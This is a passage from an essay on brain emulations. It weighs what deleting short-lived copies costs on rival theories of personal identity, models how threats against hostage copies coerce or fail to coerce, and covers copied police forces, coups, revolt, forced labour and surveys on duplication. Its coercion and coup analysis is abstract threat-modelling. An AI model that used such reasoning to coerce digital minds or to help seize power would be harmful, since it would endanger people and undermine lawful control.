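She can commit her copies to it only about as firmly as she can commit herself. They inherit her intentions and will carry them out unless they change their minds, and Parfit says the same of people within a single life. We often defend people's right to change their minds. A patient who signed a consent form last week, for example, can still refuse just before surgery. If copy six has the same right, the publisher can't count on the morning's agreement still holding at half past four.

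It is also unclear whether copy six agreed to anything. In *A Response* (1987), Parfit supposes that the traveller committed a serious crime before the scan and that a court convicts his replica, Backup. The judge reasons that Backup's memories and character are enough to make him guilty. Backup protests that he can't deserve punishment for something that happened before he existed, and Parfit thinks most people would agree with him. Copy six could likewise object that the contract was signed before she existed. If she is a new person, the publisher is ending her life without her consent. If she is in effect the woman who signed, the signature counts for more, but she also loses only a day.

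The philosopher David Lewis's account of division is an exception. As Parfit summarises it, Lewis held that the two people who exist after a division also existed before it and shared their early stages, as two bus routes can share a stretch of road. On this account, ten people sat at the translator's desk just before nine o'clock, and all ten signed. Nine of them die at five o'clock, having consented. But none of them knew which one she was, and each may have signed hoping to be the one who goes home.

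Readers' reactions to such cases can depend on which copy the story shows. In the film *The Prestige*, a magician duplicates himself night after night, and one of the two takes the applause while the other drowns in a tank below the stage. *The Tale Parfit Tells* (Read, 2015) uses the film and the novel it is based on to challenge both Parfit's conclusion and his use of a short science-fiction story to reach it. The film is a useful corrective because it makes the audience look at the man in the tank. But some of the horror comes from the drowning, which a copy that was simply deleted would not go through.

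### What rival theories count as lost

If a person is a living organism or a living brain, the original translator died when the scanner destroyed her brain, and no emulation is her. A theory of human survival then doesn't settle whether anyone dies at five, because an emulation is a new kind of being. The nearest equivalent theory for software would say that a copy survives only on the computer she runs on, so moving her to another computer would kill her, which seems hard to believe.

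In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines that a scanner uploads a man called Dave without harming him. BioDave, who keeps the original body, will naturally think that he is Dave and that the upload, DigiDave, is a copy with no claim to his friends and possessions. But if Dave doesn't survive as DigiDave in this case, it is unclear why he would if the scanner had destroyed his brain. Chalmers thinks that the best answer for someone who hopes to survive uploading is to treat the case as a division, in which Dave survives in Parfit's sense as both. This leaves open whether both have a right to Dave's possessions.

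The question is harder for the ten translators, because none of them has the original body. If the operator starts all ten from the same saved state, the copy that continues has no better claim to the translator's home and husband than copy six, and it returns to them only because of the work schedule.

Chalmers leans towards thinking that people could survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it. He is more confident that a person would survive having their neurons replaced gradually, so that the stream of consciousness never breaks, and he regards an unbroken stream as very strong grounds for believing that someone has survived. Copy six lacks those grounds, because its stream stops at five and no one continues it.

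According to closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, within certain limits. Dave could then survive as DigiDave if the scanner destroyed his brain, but would survive as BioDave if it didn't. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on such outside facts. Suppose that by four o'clock the operator has deleted all nine short-lived translators except copy six, and the continuing copy's computer then fails beyond repair. Copy six might then become the translator, though nothing about her has changed. However, Robert Nozick, who developed the theory, agrees with Parfit that an overlap of minutes can't matter much.

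A bleaker view is that each branch becomes a new person at the moment of the split. Parfit accepts something close to this, since he thinks the original is neither of the people who result from a division, but he doesn't think identity matters. Someone who accepts the view and thinks identity does matter would conclude that the operator creates several people at nine o'clock, all with a translator's memories, and kills nine of them at five o'clock.

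In *What counts as death?*, the blogger Holden Karnofsky takes a more relaxed view than Parfit. He thinks that he stops existing at every moment and that a new person replaces him. He cares about future Holdens much as he cares about friends, because they share his personality and will continue his projects and relationships. If somebody vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere, he would think of it as teleporting. If somebody made several copies, he would be all of them in one sense and none of them in another. He doesn't much mind whether his future selves exist for its own sake, but he would regret the end of the things he is involved in. By that standard, copy six loses little of what she had at nine o'clock, because the translator's marriage and career go on, though any friendship she makes at lunch ends with her.

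Now suppose the operator deletes a copy after an hour or after a year, when the copy would otherwise have had forty years to live.

| View | Loss after an hour | Loss after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit: relation R is what matters | An hour of memories and plans | A year of memories and attachments, with only a weaker link to the continuing copy |
| Karnofsky: projects and relationships matter most | Almost nothing | Whatever she began that year and nobody else will continue |
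| Each branch is a new person, and identity matters | Nearly 40 years of possible life | About 39 years of possible life |
| A person is a living brain | Unclear, since the human died at the scan | Equally unclear |

On Parfit's view the loss starts close to zero and grows, while on the new-person view it starts at forty years and slowly shrinks. The two views therefore disagree most about the shortest-lived copies, which Hanson expects to be the most common. Keeping shifts short would reduce the harm if Parfit is right, but if the new-person view is right, it would mean more deaths for the same amount of work. An operator who wanted to be cautious about killing people therefore couldn't rely on short shifts alone.

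Parfit doesn't say how fast the relation weakens between a few minutes and forty years. After a year, the continuing copy has changed too, so each copy has a year of experience that the other lacks. The year-long copy may also have come to love people whom the continuing copy has never met. The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested that we might think of many coexisting replicas of a person as tokens of a single type, like copies of one book. A copy who thought of herself as the type could lose a token without much regret. But Williams and Parfit agree that someone who loved one of these tokens would gradually stop loving the type, because the history shared with that token would come to matter more. A copy's attachment to her own life might change in the same way.

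### What a copy could believe and still fear

If Parfit is right, a copy's terror at five to five, just before her deletion, is irrational, but it can still make her refuse to finish her chapter. In his 1987 paper, Parfit separates two kinds of concern people have about their own future. Derivative concern comes from caring about other things. For example, a mother may want to stay alive to protect her children, and a continuing copy who looks after them meets that concern completely. Direct concern includes the dread of pain and death, and a promise that the children will be cared for does little to relieve it.

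Parfit reports that reviewing his arguments "for a while stuns" even his direct concern for himself, but his old belief comes back when he forgets them. He writes in the book that his remaining fears seem irrational to him, so he still has some. He had spent years on the subject, and he was describing an imaginary death.

Parfit's reasoning also implies that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated. He concludes that people who grasped this would care less about their own futures, caring about themselves tomorrow only as much as they would about a mere replica. So a copy might become calm because she cares about all her copies as she does herself, or because she has stopped caring much about herself. In either case she would accept deletion, but in the second she would also worry less about what happened to the continuing copy.

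An operator could test how much copy six minds being deleted by offering, at half past four, to delete the continuing copy instead for a fee. Parfit allows that a mild preference for keeping one's own body need not be irrational, and compares it to wanting to keep one's own wedding ring rather than an exact duplicate. On his view, copy six might reasonably pay a little. If she offered everything she had, being the one who continues must matter a great deal to her, even if she said otherwise that morning.

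Karnofsky is more hopeful about living with such views. He invites sceptics to spend a week fully convinced that a new person replaces them at every moment. He guesses that they would soon feel and act normally, because caring about one's future selves has nearly the same effect as caring about oneself. He says he probably doesn't fear death the way most people do. This is some evidence that a human mind can be comfortable with the idea, and Hanson's argument requires only a few such minds. But unlike copy six, who has no future selves after five o'clock, everyone who tries the experiment will still have some to care about when the week is over.

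Parfit's calm didn't last, but that might matter less to an emulation than it did to him. An operator could save the translator's state just after she had gone through the arguments, while her fear was still faint, and start every short-lived copy from that point. A copy who ran for an hour might finish before the fear returned, but one who ran for a year would have to keep persuading herself.

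## Threats, hostages and the logic of refusal

Suppose a law firm plans to delete the fourth copy of an emulated employee at six o'clock. At two, it threatens to delete her immediately unless she backdates a document. If she sees the continuing copy as herself, she stands to lose only four hours by refusing, and few people would commit forgery to avoid that. A human employee threatened at gunpoint stands to lose decades of life.

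Many people who do wrong under threat of death do it because they have only one life. Workers who see their copies as themselves would not have that reason to give in, and might be very hard to coerce into crime. Even if the fourth copy dies, the continuing copy has the same conscience and could take up the pensioners' cause if she heard about it.

But the attitude that makes the copy brave also makes it easier for the firm to get rid of her. A government that kills a human dissident has to deal with relatives, a funeral and sometimes a riot. When the firm deletes the fourth copy four hours early, the continuing copy may think it no worse than the usual evening deletion. The firm can also influence her through her clan, by winning its loyalty or by threatening its other members.

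### A small model of refusal

A simple model shows how both cases can be right. None of the writers discussed here proposed it, and its numbers are only for illustration. Suppose that an emulation refuses an order when

M > (1 − i)D + i·n·H

M is how much the emulation would mind, on moral grounds, having done what the operator wants. D is how much she would mind her own deletion if she cared about no other copy. Her identification with her copies, i, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The operator threatens to inflict a harm of H on each of n other copies. As i rises, she minds her own deletion less and minds harm to the others more.

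Let M be 30 and D be 100. With no hostages, an emulation with i = 0 would lose 100 by refusing, so she obeys. One with i = 0.9 would lose 10 and refuses, as would anyone whose identification is above 0.7. Suppose the operator then threatens 100 other copies with a harm of 1 each, perhaps an unpleasant hour. The second emulation's loss from refusing rises to 10 + 90 = 100, and she obeys too.

| Identification (i) | Cost of refusing, no hostages | Cost with 20 hostages | Cost with 100 hostages |
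|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (obeys) | 100 (obeys) | 100 (obeys) |
| 0.5 | 50 (obeys) | 60 (obeys) | 100 (obeys) |
| 0.8 | 20 (refuses) | 36 (obeys) | 100 (obeys) |
| 0.9 | 10 (refuses) | 28 (refuses) | 100 (obeys) |
| 1 | 0 (refuses) | 20 (refuses) | 100 (obeys) |

The last column stays the same because the total harm to the hostages equals D. Identification makes an emulation harder to coerce when that total is smaller than D and easier to coerce when it is larger. Suppose the order is to take part in a massacre, so that M is 200, and the operator threatens 500 copies. An emulation who cares nothing for her copies would lose 100 by refusing, so she refuses and dies. One with i = 0.9 would lose 460, so she takes part.

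The operator often needs fewer hostages. If the forger has i = 0.9, 23 are enough. With 30, she would not refuse at any degree of identification, because the harm to the hostages would then be morally as bad as the forgery.

What the operator threatens to do to the hostage copies also matters. An emulation who accepts her own deletion because other copies will continue should accept theirs for the same reason, so a threat to delete 99 copies out of 100 might hardly move her. Pain is different, because a copy's agony is just as bad when another copy is comfortable. The same is true of the dissenter's own pain, which is not in the model. That pain would make refusing worse for her at every value of i, so losing her fear of deletion would not protect her against torture. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that an operator could torture an emulation without leaving physical evidence.

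A threat to delete every copy and saved state brings back the fear of death, because deletion was a small loss only when some version of the emulation would carry on. If an emulation with i = 0.9 minds losing all her versions as much as a human minds dying, her loss is (0.1 × 100) + (0.9 × 100) = 100, and she obeys. A single saved state on a computer that the operator can't reach would greatly weaken this threat. The remarried copy at the rival firm might too, but only to the extent that the lawyer still sees that copy as herself.

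Hanson describes a related danger, that pirates who steal one copy of an emulation might make millions more and torture them into working. He expects emulations to be somewhat paranoid about this, and to prefer physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct when somebody breaks in. An emulation who regards deletion as a small loss would easily accept such a device, since destroying one copy prevents the pirates from getting any hostages. The lawyer's copies could not use this defence, because the firm controls the machines they run on.

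The most doubtful step in the model is multiplying by n. People seldom seem to mind a hundred small harms a hundred times as much as one. If an emulation's concern grew only with the square root of the number of copies, 100 hostages would count as ten. The harm she weighs against refusing at i = 0.9 would then be 19, and she would refuse after all. An operator could make up for this by threatening each hostage with something worse.

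### A reputation for not giving in

The model so far covers a single threat, but a firm that runs the same lawyer every day can repeat the threat every day. If the fourth copy gives in to save the 100 hostages, the firm learns that copies from this saved state give in, and it can try again. Obeying then means a loss of 30 for her own forgery, plus 0.9 × 30 = 27 for each later copy who has to do something equally bad. With three such copies the total is 111, more than the loss of 100 from refusing. Her concern for her copies therefore makes refusing the better choice if she expects at least three more such orders and thinks that one refusal will stop them.

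Whether a refusal would stop the firm depends on how much the firm would lose by carrying out its threat. Suppose the forged document is worth 50 to the firm, and hurting the hostages would lose it 5 in work. On average, the firm then gains from making the threat as long as copies give in more than about one time in eleven. A clan with a settled policy of refusing might keep below that rate, and the firm could confirm this by testing as many copies as it likes. The policy works much less well against a threat to delete one copy. The firm planned to delete her anyway, so it loses almost nothing by going ahead and gains even if the threat rarely works. The policy works best against a threat to wipe out the whole clan, because the firm would lose its lawyer for good. The most frightening threat might therefore also be the least believable, unless the firm can easily replace her.

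The firm could also keep restarting the lawyer from eight o'clock and trying new lies, such as that the date on the document is a typing error or that a judge has approved the change. A policy of defying threats doesn't protect her against lies. Suppose each new approach has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. The firm then has a 63% chance of getting its document within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. Unlike a human dissident, who can warn others and be on her guard after refusing once, each restarted copy meets the request as if for the first time.

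### Threats against relatives

Authoritarian governments that can't reach their critics abroad often threaten the critics' families at home. In *Going after the family*, Moss, Michaelsen and Kennedy (2022) drew on 246 interviews with activists from Syria, Iran, Egypt and Libya living abroad. Agents had beaten or jailed some of the activists' relatives, taken away others' jobs or passports, and made a few denounce the activist on television. In 2017, 85 journalists at the BBC's Persian service, more than half its staff, reported that the authorities had interrogated their relatives.

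The threats often worked, though seldom completely. Activists with little commitment to the cause and few allies in their new country went silent. Those with strong commitment and strong allies, such as a well-known broadcaster or members of parliament, continued in public. Most of the interviewees did something in between, such as breaking off contact with their families or working anonymously. An Iranian editor shouted at his father over the telephone, hoping that the agents listening in would decide the father was useless as a hostage.

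Moss and colleagues don't treat their sample as statistically representative, and because they interviewed activists, it largely leaves out people whom such threats had silenced for good. Even so, the results fit the model fairly well. Commitment raises M, and caring about relatives increases what a person stands to lose by refusing. The interviews also give some support to a policy of holding out. Another Iranian editor said staff came to understand that if they stepped back, the authorities would know their weak point and press harder. But others who held out saw the pressure on their families continue or return.

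A Syrian living in Europe said he could answer for harm to himself, but "I cannot be responsible for the harm on other people." This distinction would matter to emulations. A copy who believes that the hostages literally are her might feel entitled to accept pain on their behalf, as she might for herself, while one who loves them as separate people might feel she has no such right. The first might therefore refuse an order that the second obeys, even though both have the same value of i in the model.

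The hostages would also have nearly the same conscience as the dissenter. Moss and colleagues found that families could relieve some of an activist's guilt by giving permission to speak out. The fourth copy can guess whether her copies, if asked beforehand, would want her to forge a document to spare them an hour of pain. She can also guess that they might answer differently once the pain had started.

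Most of the exiles had not accepted death themselves. Suicide attackers in the second Palestinian uprising, between 2000 and 2005, are a closer match in that respect, although they were killing people and the fourth copy is refusing to do wrong. The attackers had put themselves beyond punishment, and the Israeli army responded by demolishing their families' homes. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, compared districts month by month. When punitive demolitions in a district rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the number of suicide attackers from an average district fell by 11.7% in the following month. The army also demolished houses because of their location, regardless of who owned them. A similar rise in those demolitions was associated with 48.7% more attackers.

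The first of these findings has not held up well. Fallah (2024) reanalyzed the same data in *No, Punitive House Demolition Does Not Reduce Suicide Bombing*. The original analysis controlled for differences between years, but the fighting changed from month to month. In the spring of 2002 the army launched a large offensive, arresting and killing many militants, and demolished many more houses in the same period. When Fallah controlled for monthly changes and arrests, the effect of punitive demolitions was no longer statistically significant, while arrests were associated with fewer attacks. An Israeli military committee also concluded in 2005 that the demolitions didn't deter attackers.

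Fallah suggests that anger and a wish for revenge may help explain why the policy failed. The evidence for a backlash is stronger where the punishment was indiscriminate. Freedman and Klor, in *When Deterrence Backfires*, report that demolitions aimed at particular militants did not change Palestinian political opinion, while those based on location made it more radical and led to more attacks. The model leaves out this effect because M stays fixed whatever the operator does. A lawyer who is unsure whether to backdate a document might become quite sure she should refuse after watching the firm hurt a hundred of her copies.

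The human cases suggest that hostages do influence people with a conscience, but less reliably than the arithmetic implies. They also show that allies matter. The BBC complained to the United Nations about the treatment of its journalists' families, and an Egyptian in Germany threatened to publicize his father's arrest through politicians and reporters he knew. But a copy who runs for ten hours on her employer's computer may have no way to tell anyone that the firm is threatening her.

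### Who finds out and who pays

If the firm deletes the fourth copy straight after she refuses, her knowledge of the order may disappear with her. In that case, the continuing copy doesn't know about the fraud, so the clan can't protest, and the firm can give the job to the fifth copy or to another lawyer. The fourth copy has taken no part in the fraud, but the pensioners may be no better off.

Hanson describes a benign use of the same feature in *Rules*, the chapter on law in *The Age of Em*. A short-lived police copy looks through someone's private files and then ends, revealing only that it found no violation. This would protect privacy very well, and an employer could protect its secrets the same way.

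The clan could defend itself by insisting that every copy send back a message over a channel the firm doesn't control, and by treating a missing message as a warning. *Rules* also suggests that courts could use archived minds from just before an important event to infer what a person knew and intended. A judge could start the fourth copy from an archive made at one minute past two and ask her about the document. This would work only if such an archive existed and the firm hadn't erased it.

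A clan that did find out might still side with the firm, because its members may owe money together. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse to lend to an emulation whose copy has deliberately defaulted, or could lend to a whole clan at once. He also thinks that holding all copies responsible for what any one of them does would be a workable rule, though perhaps not an ideal one. Suppose the lawyer's clan has 1,000 members and a contract with the firm that fines the clan whenever a copy disobeys. A fine that harms each member by only 0.1 does a total harm of 100, as much as the threat against the 100 hostages. Even members who don't care about the fourth copy would have a reason to make her obey, and they know better than anyone which arguments are likely to persuade her.

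Legal scholars have defended collective punishment on these grounds. *Collective sanctions widely realized* quotes Daryl Levinson, who wrote that members of a group may be in a good position to "identify, monitor, and control" the person responsible. According to *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023), the few articles on collective liability as a policy mostly praise it for encouraging members to watch one another and expose culprits, and say little about its drawbacks. Copies would be unusually good at watching one another, since each could ask herself what she would do in the other's place.

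Shared liability makes the clan enforce whatever rule carries the penalty. If a court fined the whole clan for forgery, the other members would want the fourth copy to refuse, and might pay for a lawyer of her own. Hanson notes that clans could insure themselves against such fines. An insurer would have its own reasons to investigate how the clan's copies behave and, as an outsider, might also notice if one of them disappeared.

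### Forces made from one saved state

Shulman imagines a government whose army and police are copied from one tested saved state. It could staff its bureaucracy the same way. He suggests there might be one such official for every other resident, which would allow very close surveillance.

A force of copies could be much more dangerous than an ordinary one, even if no single copy is more obedient than an ordinary officer. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers to follow an unlawful order, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 obey is about 0.6%. If they are copies who all decide alike, it is 95%. In the other 5% of cases the entire force refuses, but the plotters can find that out beforehand by trying the order on a few copies in a staged emergency. They could then change the wording or pick another saved state.

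A parliament could use the same method to prevent a coup. It could choose a saved state whose copies had refused every unlawful order in thousands of tests, so a general who wanted to seize power would have nobody to carry out the orders. Such forces might therefore protect either a liberal constitution or a lasting tyranny, as Shulman says. The result depends on who chooses the saved state, who tests it and who can later replace it. In practice the copies would not decide quite alike, because those outside parliament would see different things from those guarding a power station.

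Identifying with their copies plays only a small part in this. The copies act alike because they started alike, and they would do so even if they disliked one another. Identifying with one another would help mainly by making them content to be replaced often.

Mixing copies of different people would restore some of the protection that human forces get from disagreement. Shulman proposes something similar for treaties between distrustful states. Each state would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and every member would have an independent way to alert the world to a violation. The operator would regularly reset the teams to saved versions so they could not carry secrets home. A country could require mixed teams for its own police, so that an unlawful order would succeed only if copies of several different people were willing to obey it.

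Hanson saw backed-up soldiers mostly as another case of cheaper labour, and he drew no conclusion about whether attackers or defenders would benefit. Such soldiers need not fear the enemy, but they depend on whoever keeps the backups. If their own government keeps the backups, a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd may lose both her present life and her chance of another, so she could still be afraid of her commander.

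Hanson also considers whether emulations might revolt, comparing this to short people rising up one night to kill all the tall ones. Short people don't do this, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because they might be the next group to suffer. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, and slaves and other segregated classes have often rebelled. Hanson advises letting emulations live, work and trade with ordinary people, and thinks it would be especially unwise to treat them as property. Integration might make a violent takeover less likely. It might also make it easier for individual emulations to refuse, since those with friends outside the firm would have somebody to tell, as the exiles with strong allies did.

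### Caplan and Hanson on docile workers

Bryan Caplan doubts that emulations would refuse much. He thinks a large majority would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". Most people would not regard them as human, so the law would not protect them, and their owners would choose docile brains to copy. An owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives to excel and see how much they achieved. The owner could then demand the same from every other copy and threaten horrible pain if they fell short. Caplan also doubts that emulations would be conscious, and says that if they were not, the result would be wonderful for humans and would hurt nobody.

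Hanson replied in *The Future of Slavery* that owners who controlled everything and relied on pain tended to use slaves for simple work such as rowing galleys, digging silver or picking cotton. When a job needed judgement or a slave had good opportunities for sabotage, owners more often let him make some decisions and earn money, sometimes enough to buy his freedom. Hanson expects most emulation jobs to be complex, so he thinks debt would usually motivate workers better than slavery. He adds in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots.

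Caplan answers that most research on motivation concerns people who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing for their lives. He argues that past slave owners mixed threats with rewards because they didn't know how much each slave could do, so a harsh quota would have made them punish people who were already trying their best. If an owner killed everyone below the ninetieth percentile, they would lose nine-tenths of their workers. An owner of copies would know much more precisely what each one could achieve.

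Caplan is right that evidence about free workers doesn't settle what happens to workers who can't leave. But one group of scientists is weak evidence for a claim about nearly all emulations, and those scientists may have had other reasons to work hard. Knowing a copy's ability also helps the firm less when the work is new. The firm can tell how fast the lawyer reads a contract, but it may not know whether she missed a clause on purpose.

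Scanning destroys the brain, so *Caplan Debate Status* argues that the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. Hanson finds this somewhat reassuring, but those expectations can turn out wrong, and the copies would remain. *The Future of Slavery* concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill every slave job in the economy.

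In Caplan's argument, selection and pain make workers docile, whether or not they see their copies as themselves. In terms of the model, the owner picks people with a low M and then threatens a kind of harm that identification doesn't reduce. An owner who followed Caplan's plan might even prefer workers who cared nothing for their copies. A copy who expected others to continue would be less frightened by a life-or-death test. She would also have a reason to work a little slowly, because she would know that if she did her best, the owner would demand as much from all her copies.

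## Surveys and experiments on duplicates and the fear of death

An emulation would wake up with the scanned person's beliefs about survival, as a respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) points out. A faithful emulation of an uploading enthusiast would stay enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would probably be unhappy to find itself running on a computer, unless the sceptic had come to terms with the idea beforehand. Living people's opinions are therefore some guide to what emulations would think, at least on their first day.

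### Would the person survive?

Professional philosophers gave their views on a list of standard problems in the PhilPapers Surveys of 2009 and 2020. One problem is a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, as Parfit's machine does. Of the 1,575 philosophers who answered in 2020, 40% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller dies and 35% that the traveller survives, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. The share choosing death was higher for mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain. Of the 1,016 who answered that question, 54% chose death and 27% survival.

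A reader quoting the 2009 results on the website Christ and Pop Culture gives 36% for survival in the teletransporter and 31% for death. PhilPeople advises against comparing these figures directly with those from 2020, because the organisers asked a different population that year. The apparent swing towards death may therefore not reflect a change of opinion. The organisers also changed the format, and philosophers had fewer ways to endorse a combination of views in 2009, which may help to explain why more of them ended up under "other".

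The pessimism about uploading is somewhat puzzling, since 44% of philosophers favoured a psychological view of personal identity and an emulation would have the person's psychology. Some may doubt that software can be conscious, as only 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be. An emulation thinking about her copies could set that doubt aside, because they are software, as she is. The teletransporter is a closer comparison for her. But it destroys the traveller before the replica wakes, so philosophers who chose survival did not have to say what happens when the traveller and the replica are both alive.

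People who work in biostasis, the preservation of people after legal death in the hope of reviving them later, are much more optimistic. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 of them to complete a questionnaire, and 22 did. Sixteen at least leaned towards the view that an optimal emulation of themselves, or of someone they knew who had signed up for preservation, would be a genuine revival.

| Question and respondents | Survival | Death | Other or unsure |
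|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, philosophers, 2009 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Teletransporter, philosophers, 2020 | 35% | 40% | 26% |
| Uploading, philosophers, 2020 | 27% | 54% | 19% |
| Emulation as revival, biostasis workers, 2025 | 73% | 23% | 5% |

Twenty-two people recruited through a conference and its speakers' contacts aren't a representative sample of any larger group. But if scanning destroys the brain, the first volunteers may well come from such circles, and most of them would presumably expect to survive the scan.

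That belief doesn't settle what they would think about copies, and the questionnaire had no question about branches. In discussing the literature, McKenzie and colleagues note that some supporters of emulation think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending it would be a death. Others think a person consists mainly of memories, so deleting a branch might be permissible as long as the memories persist. Even the second view gives a short-lived copy only partial comfort, because her memories of the afternoon don't persist unless somebody archives them.

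According to the same paper, a person who thinks the emulation would be her has more reason to worry about who controls the computer than a person who thinks it would be a stranger. The hostage problem could start before the scan, if a volunteer declines because she expects to care what happens to her copies.

### One person in two places

Philosophers have mostly assumed that nobody can be in two places at once, and that ordinary people agree. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri tested whether they do, using six online experiments with about 100 to 150 participants each. In the first, a man called Derek uses a teletransporter at home on Earth. Half the participants read that he wanted to visit his wife on Venus, and that a figure stepped out of a machine there and hugged her. The others read that he also wanted to visit his mother on Mars, and that a second figure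 appeared there at the same moment and hugged her.

In the version with two figures, 70% of participants said that Derek hugged both his wife and his mother. When Weaver and Turri asked where Derek was at the end of the story, only 56% ticked both planets. Some participants may therefore have used the name "Derek" loosely, as one might say that a family was at two weddings on the same day.

The result held up in a version of the story where surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies. 73% of participants said he hugged both his wife and his mother. Perhaps they were copying the women's judgement, or couldn't bear for either to lose him, so the next experiment had two figures fetch things Derek had left on two planets. In this version, 78% said Derek had fetched both, and it made no difference whether the things were clothes or his infant children. It also made no difference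 whether the two figures stayed for a second, an hour or a week, or whether one gained five pounds while the other lost five.

So people with no training in the subject seem to accept quite easily that a person can continue as two people at once. This helps Hanson's argument, which would otherwise depend on finding people willing to hold a view that most others thought absurd. But in these stories, neither Derek is about to die while the other lives on. A participant who believes that Derek is on both Venus and Mars might still be horrified if someone shot the one on Mars. The two Dereks also change only slightly over the week, without major experiences such as falling in love or discovering that an employer is dishonest.

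### Dividing money before a split

People are less sure when the story is about them. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, asked 704 Americans to imagine that they were travelling through hyperspace when the travel agency called to say that, because of an accident, two people, A and B, would arrive in their place. The researchers divided the traveller's body, personality, memories, friends and possessions between the two. If A got the traveller's memories, for instance, B got those of a random stranger of the same age and sex. Each participant saw one of the 32 possible divisions and had to decide, before arriving, how to split $100,000 in compensation between A and B.

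The most common answer was to give each person half the money. On average, participants gave more to a person who inherited their personality or their memories. Inheriting their body, friends or possessions made no significant difference. The splits were more unequal when one person inherited both personality and memories. When personality went to one person and memories to the other, more than half the participants divided the money roughly equally.

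Participants tended to say that they had survived the accident but were not the same person as before. This is close to Parfit's view that survival can matter without identity. However, participants disagreed sharply in ways the average response doesn't show. Some strongly agreed that they were now two people, while a larger number strongly disagreed.

The experiment comes close to measuring what people would give to a copy. Woike and colleagues' participants are like Shulman's emulation A just before she splits into B and C, and many of them did treat their two successors alike, as he expects A to. But the experiment doesn't test what they would do after the split, as B. Someone who gives each successor $50,000 beforehand might, once she has become B, be very reluctant to give her $50,000 to C.

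Equal splits also call for caution because they are common among strangers. In experiments where one person divides money with another who has no say, more than a quarter of participants who aren't students choose half each. The study of successors also used imaginary money, and it gave each trait to only one successor, so no participant faced two people who both had her whole mind, as an emulation's copies would. A better test would describe two complete copies and ask each participant to choose twice, first as the person about to be copied and then as a copy who has just learned which one she is. It could then replace the money with something she would hate to lose, such as twenty years of life. The gap between her two answers would indicate how likely an agreement made before copying is to last afterwards.

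### Who likes the idea of uploading?

Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, studied moral reactions to uploading among 952 people in four groups: Americans recruited online, two sets of visitors to a public library in Finland, and Finnish students. They all read about a scientist who takes tiny machines into his body. The machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy each neuron's function to a computer. The machines then shut down, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated whether he had acted rightly.

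Some details that matter to philosophers had no measurable effect on approval: whether the scientist woke up in a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and whether his heart kept beating after his brain had stopped. Readers of science fiction approved more. People who care a lot about moral purity and people who are easily disgusted by sexual matters approved less. People's reactions to uploading may therefore have little to do with any theory of survival.

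In one of the library groups, people who were more anxious about death also approved more of the scientist. This could count against the claim that copies would be calm, because if fear of death draws people to uploading, operators would be copying people who are more afraid of dying than others are. But the link was weak, and it was no longer statistically significant once Laakasuo and colleagues controlled for disgust.

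They also report that people who condemn suicide approved of uploading more, and conclude that participants saw it as a way to extend life. But they describe high scores on the suicide scale as meaning that a person accepts suicide. If that is right, their result shows that people who condemn suicide approved of uploading less.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality*, a later survey of 1,007 people, found that approval of uploading was lowest among people who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered. Such people would seldom volunteer to be uploaded, so few emulations would believe that a soul goes to only one of the copies, which is one obstacle to identifying with copies.

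Volunteers for uploading might be unusually manipulative. According to Neuroscience News' *Machiavellianism Predicts Approval of Mind Upload Technology*, people who were more inclined to manipulate others for their own ends were more likely to approve of the technology. The researchers were testing a worry that uploading would appeal mainly to callous and selfish people. A clan descended from such a person would have the same trouble as Bostrom's selfish Bob and his copy, and its members might also be more willing to backdate a document for money.

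People who approve when a scientist in a story uploads may not be willing to do so themselves. Many don't want the immortality that uploading offers. *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (2026) surveyed 1,001 people and found that 77.5% accepted using a digital avatar to talk to people in other languages, but immortality was less popular than the other uses. In the 2020 survey, 45% of philosophers said they would choose immortality and 41% said they would not.

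### Monks who deny the self

It is harder to find evidence about real beliefs that people have held for years and that bear on their own deaths. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues looked for such evidence among Tibetan Buddhists. Buddhist philosophers teach that no self persists from one moment to the next, and that people fear death because they believe that one does. Parfit also expected people to fear death less if they gave up belief in a lasting self. If he and the Buddhists are right, monks and nuns who have studied this doctrine should fear death less than other people and be more willing to give up some of their own life for somebody else.

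The researchers compared Tibetan monastics in training at two places in India with lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian and nonreligious Americans. The number of participants ranged from about 520 for the questions about the self to 1,585 for the main questions about death. The researchers also asked 30 senior Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist should answer.

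The monastics had clearly absorbed the teaching. They rated how connected they were to their future selves on a scale where 100 meant "exactly the same". Their average across three time spans was 6, and all of them answered zero for five years ahead. They rejected the idea of an unchanging core self almost as firmly as the scholars said they should. When asked what reassured them about death, 95% selected a statement that no self stays the same anyway.

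The monastics were also far more afraid of losing the self than any other group. Participants answered four items about dying a year from now, such as whether the destruction of one's personality is frightening. On a scale from 1 to 7, the monastics averaged 5.74, and no other group averaged more than 3.63. The scholars thought a good Buddhist would score 2.23.

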